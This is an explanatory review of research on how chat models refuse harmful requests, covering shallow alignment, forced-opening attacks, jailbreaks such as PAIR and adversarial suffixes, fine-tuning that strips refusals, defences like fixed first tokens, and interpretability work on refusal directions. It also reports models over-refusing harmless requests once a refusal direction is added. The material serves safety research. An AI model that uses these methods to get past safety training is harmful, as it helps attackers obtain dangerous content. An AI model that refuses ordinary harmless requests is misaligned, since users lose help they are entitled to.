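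Partial compliance, like Karen's reply to Vicky, leaves out the "no". Vicky could still infer that Karen wasn't coming, but a user who gets a deliberately vague answer may conclude that the model has no more information. Zheng and colleagues themselves describe the strategy as creating an illusion of compliance. Participants may have liked it partly because they didn't notice they had been refused. They also liked full compliance best, even when playing someone with a malicious motive, so their ratings aren't enough to decide how a model ought to refuse.

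Explaining refusals helps less when they are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 questions and answers. When two of the 18 answers were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When four were refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not safety, so the result may not apply to harmful requests. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than true ones.

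People who want models to refuse more as humans do can cite these studies in favour of giving reasons and alternatives, but the studies don't show that a reason works better before the refusal than after it. In the explained refusals that Nahar and colleagues used, "I'm unable to answer that question" came first and the reason second. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the template for explained refusals also began with "I cannot", and the one for redirection began with "I can't".

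### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A pause before a person replies tells the listener something, and Rendle-Short found that this holds even for text messages. A chat model's delay before answering depends on things like prompt length, server load, and how much reasoning it produces first. A reasoning model may take longer over a borderline request, but users have no shared convention for interpreting the wait. The speed at which words appear is no better a signal. Nahar and colleagues wrote all their answers in advance and displayed them with a typewriter animation, so each answer was already complete when it began to appear.

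In an ordinary text chat, users also can't adjust a request while the model is answering and have it carry on from there. They can only stop the answer or wait for it to finish. In one of the calls that Kendrick and Torreira examined, by contrast, Gordon asks Dan whether he is going to drive in. After half a second of silence, Gordon takes a breath and adds "Or not", and after another half-second Dan says no, but that he will be downtown at 9.45. Gordon's addition made it easier for Dan to say no.

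Negotiating a refusal has to happen over several turns. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats refusals in mental health support as experiences that develop over a whole interaction. Li and colleagues coded one reply at a time, which leaves out what the user writes next and whether the model then changes its answer.

The order of the words in a response doesn't reveal when the outcome was settled, and this is the most important limit on using wording to locate a decision. The opening can even be wrong about the outcome, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or do the reverse. For this reason, Li and colleagues coded what each answer delivered.

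The data can't show how consistently a model would respond to the same prompt, because each model answered each prompt only once. A second round of answers, collected from 13 of the models three months later, had almost the same rates of the different features on the 138 prompts that both rounds shared (a correlation of 0.975). But these rates are averages over many prompts, so they could stay the same even if a model refused some requests in May and answered them in August, as long as it did the opposite with others.

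## How much of the decision sits in the opening words?

Chat models begin most refusals with one of a few stock phrases, so researchers can test the opening separately from the rest. They give a model the start of a refusal, or the start of a harmful answer, and see what it writes next. Qi and colleagues did both in 2024 and concluded that safety training had changed the models' behaviour mainly over the first few tokens, a pattern they called shallow alignment.

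They worked mostly with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model Meta released in 2023, but also tested Google's Gemma 7B. They took the harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a test set of 330 instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

### Starting with a refusal

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

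Qi and colleagues tested what such a phrase does without safety training by giving it to the corresponding base models, which had learned to predict text but not to refuse. The table shows how often the base models then gave harmful answers.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
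| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models were trained on a lot of text in which people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" don't then do what they were asked. That was enough to make them look almost as safe as the chat models. Safety training could therefore take a shortcut by making the refusal opening very likely and relying on ordinary language patterns for the rest of the response.

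Some opening words lead to a refusal more reliably than others. An apology can introduce something other than a refusal, and about 14% of answers that began with "I apologize" were still harmful. Adding "but I cannot" removed most of those.

### Where the chat model differs from its base

If safety training had taken this shortcut, the chat model should differ from its base model mainly in the opening words. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the two models on harmful answers to the 330 requests, one for each, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. The results fit this prediction for both Llama and Gemma. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to those of the base model, which had no safety training.

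This could go unnoticed in ordinary use, because a model that never writes the first token of a harmful answer never gives that answer, even if it would certainly finish the answer once someone else supplied that token.

The divergence curve is weak evidence by itself, though. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found the difference between chat and base models also fades in answers unrelated to safety. Any two models may agree more as an answer grows, because the text so far limits what can sensibly come next. To find out whether refusal in particular fades, researchers have to start a harmful answer for the model and see whether it stops.

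### Starting with a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the opening tokens of prepared harmful answers and let the model continue. Without a forced opening, the share of harmful answers was close to zero. It rose to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty.

Nearly three quarters of the rise came from the first five tokens. Five tokens are only three or four words, too few to contain much harmful information, so they probably worked by setting the direction of the answer. Going from twenty tokens to forty made no clear difference.

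The other 43% of answers are harder to interpret. Some may have been refusals, and others may have been harmful but scored below 5. Even the Llama base model reached the top score only 68.6% of the time without a forced opening, so 57% may be close to the limit for a model of this size. Llama-2 is also old and small, so its percentages are a poor guide to how current models respond to forced openings, especially longer ones.

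Attackers can also try to get a compliant opening without writing it themselves. In one kind of attack, software searches for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing. The search usually targets only the opening, yet the attack produced harmful answers to 36.5% of the HEx-PHI requests. Varying the sampling settings alone produced them for 54.9%. Qi and colleagues attribute both results to shallow alignment. The first result is less direct evidence than a forced opening, because the added string stays in the prompt and may also affect later tokens.

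### Six steps of harmful training

A few steps of further training can undo a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using 64 examples at each step. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. By then the model had been trained on each example about four times.

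This training changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens because of how training measures error. At each token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a chat model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001 and a later token a probability of 0.5, the losses are 6.9 and 0.7. Larger losses generally lead to larger corrections, and in this experiment both were largest at the start.

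The fine-tuning pattern is partly a result of the divergence pattern, so it isn't fully independent evidence that the early tokens matter. A variant of the training provides better evidence. It kept the model's predictions close to the original model's, mainly for the first five tokens, and the rate of harmful responses was 4.6% instead of 88.9%.

The opening may not explain the whole effect of fine-tuning. When the model was forced to begin with up to forty tokens of a harmful answer, 57% of its responses were harmful, well below the 87.9% after six steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning's smaller changes at later tokens may have made the answers more complete, or the borrowed openings may have been a poor fit for Llama.

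Even harmless training can weaken refusals. After training on summaries of everyday dialogues, Llama's rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, and Qi and colleagues suspect that changes to the early tokens contributed. The same training raised the rate for a version of Gemma only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Both models relied on stock openings, so this reliance alone doesn't determine how easily a model loses its refusals.

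### Fixing a single token

Because the decision to refuse is concentrated at the start of a response, a developer can also defend a model by controlling how its answers begin. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, proposed fixing only the first token of every answer. They collected 72 refusals from each model, counted how often each first token appeared, and made the model begin every answer with a token drawn in proportion to those counts.

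The first token of a refusal was usually "I". It began 87.5% of the refusals from Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% of those from Vicuna-7B, another early open model. In a later revision, Gu and colleagues reported that it began every refusal they collected from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Refusals by newer models are therefore at least as uniform in their first token, even though many no longer include an apology.

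Starting every answer with "I" blocked many attacks. In an attack called PAIR, a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. It succeeded against Vicuna 88% of the time without the defence and 6% with it. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate of eight attacks fell from 51% to 15%. Gu and colleagues also tried starting every answer with "Hi", which fits an acceptance as well as a refusal. This had a much smaller effect, reducing PAIR's success against Vicuna to 46%. It may have worked to that extent because any unexpected first word disrupts the opening that the attack was designed to produce.

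Forcing a response to start with "I" makes it easy for the model to refuse, but the request still largely determines whether it does. When Llama-2 was asked how to wrap a present, it continued from the forced token with "I'm glad you asked!" and a list of instructions. On a set of harmless questions that sound sensitive, fixing the token raised Llama's refusal rate only from 41.2% to 42.4%, although Gemma-2's rose from 12.0% to 20.8%.

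The longer the fixed opening, the less the request influences the answer. Fixing one token lowered the rated usefulness of Llama-2's answers to harmless requests by about 1.5%, fixing two lowered it by 11%, and fixing four lowered it by 23.5%. This is presumably because it is harder to give a helpful answer after "I cannot" than after "I".

A few answers went against their openings. Gu and colleagues tested an attack designed to make the model follow "I" with an offer of help. In their example, Llama-2 offered help, then wrote "However" and refused. None of the 20 attack prompts succeeded on any of four models, though the prompts had been found using only Llama-2. Vicuna did the opposite when it received a harmful request disguised as a programming exercise. It followed the forced "I" with a remark about having improved the code, and then complied.

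### Reading a refusal from a few tokens

Howard and colleagues used a response's opening words to detect refusals, so that random sampling would not undo them. In their method, refusal-gated decoding, the model starts an answer under greedy decoding, and after each token software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, the software discards it and samples a new answer as usual. If it keeps matching, the user receives the greedy refusal.

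On requests the models would answer anyway, the check added an average of 1.4 to 3.1 tokens, depending on the model. Across seven open models at a temperature of 2.0, the method preserved 98.3% of greedy refusals, compared with 91.9% under ordinary sampling.

This check would miss a refusal that began like an acceptance, but Howard and colleagues found 31 of these among 8,512 greedy refusals (0.4%). Half had turned into a refusal by about the 22nd token, and 29 of the 31 did so before giving any of the requested content. The answers stopped at 128 tokens, so the count would exclude any that turned into a refusal later.

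The list failed more often because of unfamiliar wording. In at least one run, the software missed 715 of the refusals, about 8%. Most of these changed the subject, criticised the request or refused in words that weren't on the list.

Under greedy decoding, the request determines the whole answer, so being able to predict the outcome from a few tokens doesn't show that the decision happens at those tokens.

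### Who can still write the opening?

Forced openings used to be an ordinary feature of Anthropic's Claude models. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered them to give developers more control, and that attackers could exploit them. Anthropic's documentation still described the feature in 2025, with an example for that year's Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from its newer models. According to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 launched without it on February 5, 2026, and a forced opening can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released on October 7. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, also rejects forced openings. Anthropic tells developers to instead put their instructions in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation. The entry for Opus 4.6 gives no reason for the change, so it may not have been a safety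 measure.

Rejecting forced openings stops users from starting a model partway into a harmful answer, but it doesn't make the model any better at recovering. An unlucky sample or a cleverly worded request might still lead it into such an answer. Outside researchers also lose a direct way to measure recoverability on models that reject forced openings. Both attackers and researchers can still force openings on open-weight models.

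### Does the opening decide, or does the request?

The forced-opening results show that the first few words strongly affect the rest of the answer. To conclude that the model decides whether to refuse in those words, we would also need to know what determines them. A forced opening can't show this, because someone else has chosen the words.

In ordinary use, the model writes its own opening, which is very likely to be a refusal if the request is clearly harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to at most 1.5% of the HEx-PHI requests when it wrote its own opening. If we resampled its answers from the beginning, nearly all would again be harmless. By that measure, the outcome was almost settled before the first token, even though changing the first five tokens could reverse it.

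High-temperature sampling can vary the opening without forcing it. Howard and colleagues sampled ten answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each harmful request it refused under greedy decoding, or 10,190 answers at each temperature.

| Answer | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a known opening | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 45.2% |
| Coherent answer that was not a refusal | 4.3% | 6.2% |

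When random sampling led the model away from its stock phrase, it mostly refused in some other way. Known openings became 25 percentage points less common, but non-refusals rose by only 2 points. If refusing depended on the stock phrase, non-refusals should have risen more.

The true number of non-refusals is probably somewhat higher. Three AI judges labelled the answers by majority vote, and when people checked 50 answers from the wider experiment, they disagreed with five of the labels. In all five cases, the judges had labelled the answer a refusal and most of the people had not.

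This result is compatible with the forced-opening result because the two experiments used very different openings. At high temperature, the model still tends to produce openings that are fairly likely after a harmful request, such as a criticism or a change of subject, and many of these lead to a refusal. The forced openings came from harmful answers that the model would almost never have started. So a refusal doesn't need a particular phrase, but a sufficiently different opening can prevent one even when the request is harmful.

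In ordinary use, the opening matters most when the model could plausibly either refuse or comply with the request. If a refusal opening and a compliant one are equally likely, the random choice between them may determine whether the model refuses. Larsen's models may have made the decision in the first few tokens for some of the requests they refused in one run and answered in another.

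## Why does training put the decision at the start?

Developers train chat models on complete refusals, which can be long. One refusal that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama-2-7B-Chat is 325 tokens long, but safety training changed that model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens. The answers that models train on partly explain this, and how much a model can learn from each token of those answers may also contribute.

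### Example answers that never change course

Safety training often begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the model's weights to make the tokens in those refusals more likely. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write responses that start by giving harmful instructions and then refuse.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) searched the 2,163 responses in a public set of safety examples for a list of stock refusal phrases. They found that 1,922 responses (89%) opened with one of these phrases and went on to give reasons. The other 11% may include refusals worded in ways the list didn't cover.

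A model learning to predict the 50th token of an example answer receives the request and the answer's first 49 tokens. In a typical refusal, the request is declined within those 49 tokens. The model therefore gets a lot of practice at continuing a refusal, but none at starting one after 49 tokens of harmful instructions.

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, call this pattern "refusal position bias". They counted refusal words in Llama 3 chat models' answers to 800 prompts from six kinds of attack. In the 8-billion-parameter model's answers, refusal words appeared within the first five tokens in 478 cases and only after that in 2. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the counts were 441 and 2. These results fit the explanation from data but can't confirm it, because late refusals would be just as rare if something else in training had prevented them.

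### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

Many developers then use reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a scoring model trained on human judgements rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This could correct harmful behaviour at any point in an answer, but only if the model produces harmful answers during training.

Qi and colleagues argue that a model soon stops starting harmful answers during training. Suppose it starts one once in 10,000 attempts. A training run that samples 1,000 answers then has only about a 10% chance of including one. What the model would do at the 20th token of a harmful answer therefore has almost no effect on its scores, so training leaves that behavior unchanged.

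*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) shows that the correction can concentrate in the opening even while harmful answers are still common. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The argument uses the expected harm of the finished answer, which is the average harm over all the ways the model might continue the text so far. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm the same, choosing a different token can't reduce it. Young proves that such a position contributes nothing to the gradient, which determines how much training changes each weight and in which direction.

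The two imaginary models from earlier illustrate this, if we count every answer without a refusal as harmful. Before model A writes anything, there is a 9% chance that its answer will be harmful. This chance falls to 1% after "I can't" and rises to 98% after "Sure". Young measures a token's influence by how much of the variance in harm it removes. In model A, the opening removes 87% of the variance, which leaves 13% for all later tokens. In model B, which usually recovers after "Sure", the opening removes less than 4%.

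Reinforcement learning therefore mostly trains the part of the response where the model currently settles the outcome. A model that settles it in the opening gets little training in how to recover later. The training signal for the rest of the response disappears completely only if the opening fully determines the harm, which is an idealisation. Young also treats the harm score as fixed and known, while developers rely on scoring models that make mistakes.

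### Autoregressive consistency

Missing examples don't fully explain why training puts the decision at the start. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), another common method, trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. For a harmful request, the rejected answer can be a complete harmful answer, so training also makes its later tokens, such as the 50th, less likely. But it doesn't show the model a refusal at that point. The contrast between the two answers may also be strongest near the start. *Shallow Preference Signals* found that what distinguishes preferred answers is often concentrated in the early tokens.

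*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for both DPO and supervised fine-tuning based on autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken. The base models that went on to refuse after a forced "I apologize, but I cannot" showed this tendency before any safety training.

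The formal definition is much stricter. A base model has autoregressive consistency on a set of texts if, for any small number ε, there is a position after which the model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. If ε is 0.02, for example, every token after that position must have a probability above 0.98. The definition is only useful if the position comes early, because any text meets it when the position is the last token and no tokens follow.

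### Why a well-predicted token teaches little

A model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. If the correct next token has logit z and the sum is S, its probability p is e^z/S.

The training loss, −ln p, therefore equals ln S − z. Raising z increases ln S at rate p and reduces −z at rate 1, so the loss changes at rate p − 1. Raising the logit of another token, with probability q, affects only ln S, so the loss changes at rate q. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the general rule that the gradient on a logit is the model's probability for that token minus the target probability.

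Suppose a base model receives a harmful request and the training example is a refusal. The model might give the refusal's first token a probability of 0.05 and a later, predictable token 0.98.

| | First token | Later token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Loss | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| Gradient on the correct token's logit | −0.95 | −0.02 |
| Gradients on all other logits, added up | 0.95 | 0.02 |

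The gradient raising the first token's logit is almost 48 times as large as the one raising the later token's logit. The gradient on the model's weights is the gradient on the logits multiplied by how strongly each weight affects the logits. If the weights affect the logits about as strongly at both positions, the first token also has far more influence on the weights. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) similarly argues that uncertain tokens tend to dominate the updates in fine-tuning generally.

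The small gradients from the many later tokens in a long refusal could add up, but it would take 48 tokens with probability 0.98 to match one with probability 0.05, and only if they all pushed the weights in the same direction. Their gradients mostly raise the probability of different words, and each token's probability can rise by at most 0.02.

### From one token to a theorem

All positions share the same weights, so changing the weights to improve the first token could also change predictions at the hundredth. To show that late predictions hardly move, Lyu and colleagues need a further argument:

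1. Assume that the base model gives each late token a probability p above 1 − ε. Each token's probability responds to each logit at some rate, such as p(1 − p) for the correct token and its own logit. The squares of all these rates add up to at most 1 − p², which is less than 2ε. When a model is nearly certain, small changes to the logits barely affect its probabilities.
2. Assume that the weights affect the logits by no more than some constant C. The late probabilities then respond to the weights at a rate below C√(2ε).
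3. The gradient of −ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, apart from its sign. Each late token therefore contributes less than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the training gradient. In DPO, this applies to the late tokens of both answers.
4. After one small training step, the late probabilities have changed very little. They are still above 1 − ε for a slightly larger ε, so the argument works again for the next step.

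Lyu and colleagues conclude that, after a fixed number of training steps, the model's predictions late in a response remain within a chosen distance of the base model's. The theorem also requires a low enough learning rate, which limits how far the weights can move in total. They assume without proof that the model learns to open with a refusal, since nothing suppresses the gradient at early positions.

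### When the probabilities are only 0.5

Real base models predict the next token with much less certainty than the theorem requires. Lyu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability the models assigned to the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5.

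When the next token has a probability of 0.5, ε is also 0.5 and the limit in step 1 is 1. That limit excludes nothing, because the sum of squares never exceeds 0.25 for any set of probabilities. The limit excludes something only when the next token's probability is above 0.875. Below that, the theorem guarantees only that small changes in the weights cause small changes in the predictions, which is equally true of early and late tokens.

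Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't verify the assumption literally. They argue that 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, where several continuations can mean the same thing, and they treat the results as evidence for a "soft" form of autoregressive consistency. A model may indeed split its probability between "help" and "assist" while being almost certain that it is writing a refusal. But the proof requires near-certainty about the exact token, so the soft form isn't enough to support it.

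The argument still holds in a weaker form. The gradient on the correct token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. So late tokens with an average probability of 0.5 get an average gradient of 0.5, compared with 0.95 for a first token at 0.05. Each late token then has about half the effect of the first one instead of a fiftieth, and there are many more late tokens. Higher confidence on late tokens doesn't seem enough by itself to explain why the decision ends up so close to the start.

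What the model learns from late tokens may matter more than how much they change its weights. If training makes "assist" more likely than "help" in the middle of a refusal, it changes the weights without making the model more likely to refuse. This brings the explanation closer to Young's, in which a token matters only if it affects the harm.

Other measurements also suggest that training changes late predictions without making the model much more likely to recover. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared the chat and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests. The KL divergence between them fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later, still well above zero. Yet forcing the first four tokens of the chat model's answer produced harmful answers 47.5% of the time. Young's analysis allows for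 this, because changing shared weights to improve the opening also alters later predictions in ways unrelated to harm.

There is little direct evidence about gradients during safety training. Lyu and colleagues measured probabilities, and Qi and colleagues measured gradients during harmful fine-tuning, which removes refusals instead of teaching them.

### Is it the position or the uncertainty?

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to token position. They argue that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction, whereas a late token contributes only to its own part of the loss. On Lyu and colleagues' account, a late token could still produce a large gradient if it is hard for the model to predict.

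Moving the decision to a later position helps separate these explanations. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment, then a token recording its decision, and then the reply. The divergence between this model and an unaligned one was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision token and faded afterwards. If early positions always received the strongest signal, the divergence should have peaked in the opening. The result fits better with the explanation that training has the most effect where the outcome is still undecided, and it suggests that developers can move that point by changing the answer format.

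### Would longer refusals help?

Training on longer refusals does not necessarily make a model better at refusing late in a response. Once an example has opened with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", a paragraph of general safety advice is fairly easy to predict. The added text also comes after a refusal, so it gives the model no practice at stopping a harmful answer it has already begun.

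Kim and Kim ran a partial test. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, using different versions of the same refusals. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from four test sets, some of which disguise the requests to get past safety training.

| Refusals in the training data | Average length | Llama-3.1-8B complied | Mistral-7B complied |
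|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement only | 89 characters | 25% | 27% |
| Statement and reasons | 457 characters | 21% | 16% |
| Reasons only | 361 characters | 20% | 15% |

The longer refusals helped, especially with Mistral, so the models must have learned something from the later tokens. But the models did just as well without the refusal statement, which suggests that the improvement came from the reasons. This fits the gradient argument, because a model can't use a stock apology to predict the specific danger of a request, and less predictable words produce larger gradients.

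The longer refusals had mixed effects on harmless requests that sound dangerous. On one set of these, Llama answered 48% after training on statements alone and 39% after training on statements with reasons. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 31% to 37%.

Kim and Kim let the models write their own openings in all of these tests, so the lower compliance rates could come entirely from the models refusing more of the harmful requests from the start. The models need not have become any better at recovering from a harmful opening.

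## What inside the model drives a refusal, and at which tokens can it be read?

A model computes the probabilities for its first response token from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so that state must already differ between a prompt it is about to refuse and one it is about to accept. The resulting probabilities can differ greatly. *SDialog* (2025) reports that after harmful requests, Llama-3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token. After harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26.

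Researchers have tried to find out what this difference consists of and where it arises. "Where" can mean a position in the text (which token) or a depth in the network (which layer). The two are easy to confuse because people call both early or late. A signal that first appears in the last layer can still come before the whole answer, because the prompt passes through every layer before the model writes anything.

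### Finding a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the hidden states that 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions produced. At each token i of the assistant header and each layer l, they calculated a difference of means:

r(i, l) = μ(i, l) − ν(i, l)

Here μ is the average hidden state over the harmful instructions and ν is the average over the harmless ones. The header is a convenient place to read hidden states because its tokens are the same for every request. *COSMIC* (2025) adds that these tokens carry less of the request's subject matter, and that the model prepares its first output token there.

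Arditi and colleagues had one candidate direction for each combination of header token and layer. They tested each candidate on further instructions and kept the one whose removal most reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding the direction also had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent little more than the word "I".

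To save time, the search scored each candidate direction by the probability of typical first tokens of a refusal, without generating whole answers. It therefore favoured directions that control the opening of an answer, and could have missed one that matters only for refusing later.

The best direction came from the last header token in nine of the 13 models, and from the second-to-last or fifth-to-last token in the other four. The layer it came from varied much more, from about a quarter of the way through the model in Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters in Qwen 72B.

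### Removing it and adding it

To remove the direction from a hidden state x, Arditi and colleagues first scaled r to length 1, which gives r̂. They then subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, which averaged (4, 5) after harmful instructions and (1, 1) after harmless ones. The direction r is the difference between these averages, (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). If a new request has the hidden state x = (5, 5), then r̂ · x is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5, or 7. Subtracting 7 times r̂ from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. Adding the direction means computing x + r, which would turn (1, 2) into (4, 6).

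The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Unaltered, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they refused far fewer with the direction removed. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga because the poses could strain the body.

These results show that the direction influences refusal, but they don't show at which token. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every token, including the tokens the model generated in its answer. They added it at only one layer, but again at every token.

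A system prompt can also keep a model from giving harmful answers, even after the direction is removed. Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the direction from Llama-2 7B. The altered model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without a system prompt, but to 22.6% with its default system prompt, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. They speculate that the model could still follow that instruction like any other.

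An experiment in the same paper tested how the direction gets into the header, using Qwen 1.8B and one attack string, a series of characters that stops the model from refusing. After harmful instructions, the direction was strongly present at the last token of the prompt. Adding the attack string reduced it to about the level seen with harmless instructions, while a random string of the same length made little difference. Eight attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, wrote most of the signal. They normally drew on the instruction, but when the attack string was present they drew mainly on the string. The header therefore seems to collect its signal from the request, although one string and one small model are thin evidence.

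### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests that the models refused with harmless requests that they answered. A direction found this way could represent the harmfulness of the request, the coming refusal, or a mixture of the two.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining requests that a model handles wrongly, either answering a harmful one or refusing a harmless one. They compared each of these with the average refused harmful request and the average answered harmless request.

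The result depended on the token. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused resembled other harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, a few formatting tokens later, requests grouped by outcome instead, so those the model would refuse resembled one another whether or not they were harmful. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, and the last token of the request was the only one where requests grouped by harmfulness in all of their models.

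Zhao and colleagues looked at these two tokens because models refused much less when the header was missing. That observation is weak evidence by itself, since a model without the header may just continue the user's message. As they point out, the grouping could also arise if the last token of the prompt still represents harmfulness and the model misjudged how harmful the requests it got wrong were.

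Their causal test addresses this. They took a direction for harmfulness from the last token of the request and a direction for refusal from the last token of the prompt. Either one, when added, makes a model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary refusals can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A harmful request now called for an agreeable word, and a harmless one for a word that resembles a refusal. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

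| Request in the question | Unaltered model | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" when added | "No" when added |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" when subtracted | "No" when added |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm in both cases. With the refusal direction, the model still answered "No" about the cake, but this is weak evidence because a push towards refusing words would also produce "No". The bomb case is more informative, because if the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely. The model answered "No" instead, which suggests that the direction promotes words of refusal even when they are the wrong answer.

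The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Later work found similar values in other models, such as 0.16 for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model (*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, 2026).

### Registering harm without refusing

If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, it can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found this with some jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past safety training. The refusal signal at the end of the prompt was weak for jailbreaks in general, but the harmfulness signal remained strong for some kinds.

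They then used the harmfulness signal as a detector. It identified 75% of the harmful requests that persuasive wording had got past Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests, identified 17.8%. So in most of these cases, Qwen2 answered even though the information that the request was harmful was available inside it.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that different jailbreaks avoid refusals in different ways. They read the harmfulness and refusal directions near the end of the prompt, in layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. When the request asked the model to play an unrestricted character, the harmfulness signal remained but the refusal signal disappeared. When the request was disguised as a programming task, both signals were weak.

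Successful requests from PAIR, the attack that rewrites the request, registered as less harmful than ordinary harmless requests. They still activated the refusal direction, but the model complied anyway. An active refusal direction at the end of the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal.

How similar the two directions are also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B they were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers, while in Qwen2.5-7B they stayed nearly at right angles through most of the network. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction for Llama-3 8B, a closely related model, from layer 12. That direction may well represent a good deal of harmfulness as well as refusal, which would help explain why removing it suppresses refusals so well.

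### Many directions that act like one control

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a task they can't perform. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles.

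Adding any of these directions still had much the same effect. The 200 test prompts, half of which a model should refuse, were chosen so that each unaltered model got half of each kind wrong. With any one of the 11 directions added, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. None of the directions made it better at telling the two kinds apart.

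Some of this similarity comes from the strength of the push, because any two directions will look equivalent once a model refuses almost everything. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker pushes and report the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals, though the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left the refusal rates at their starting level of about 50%.

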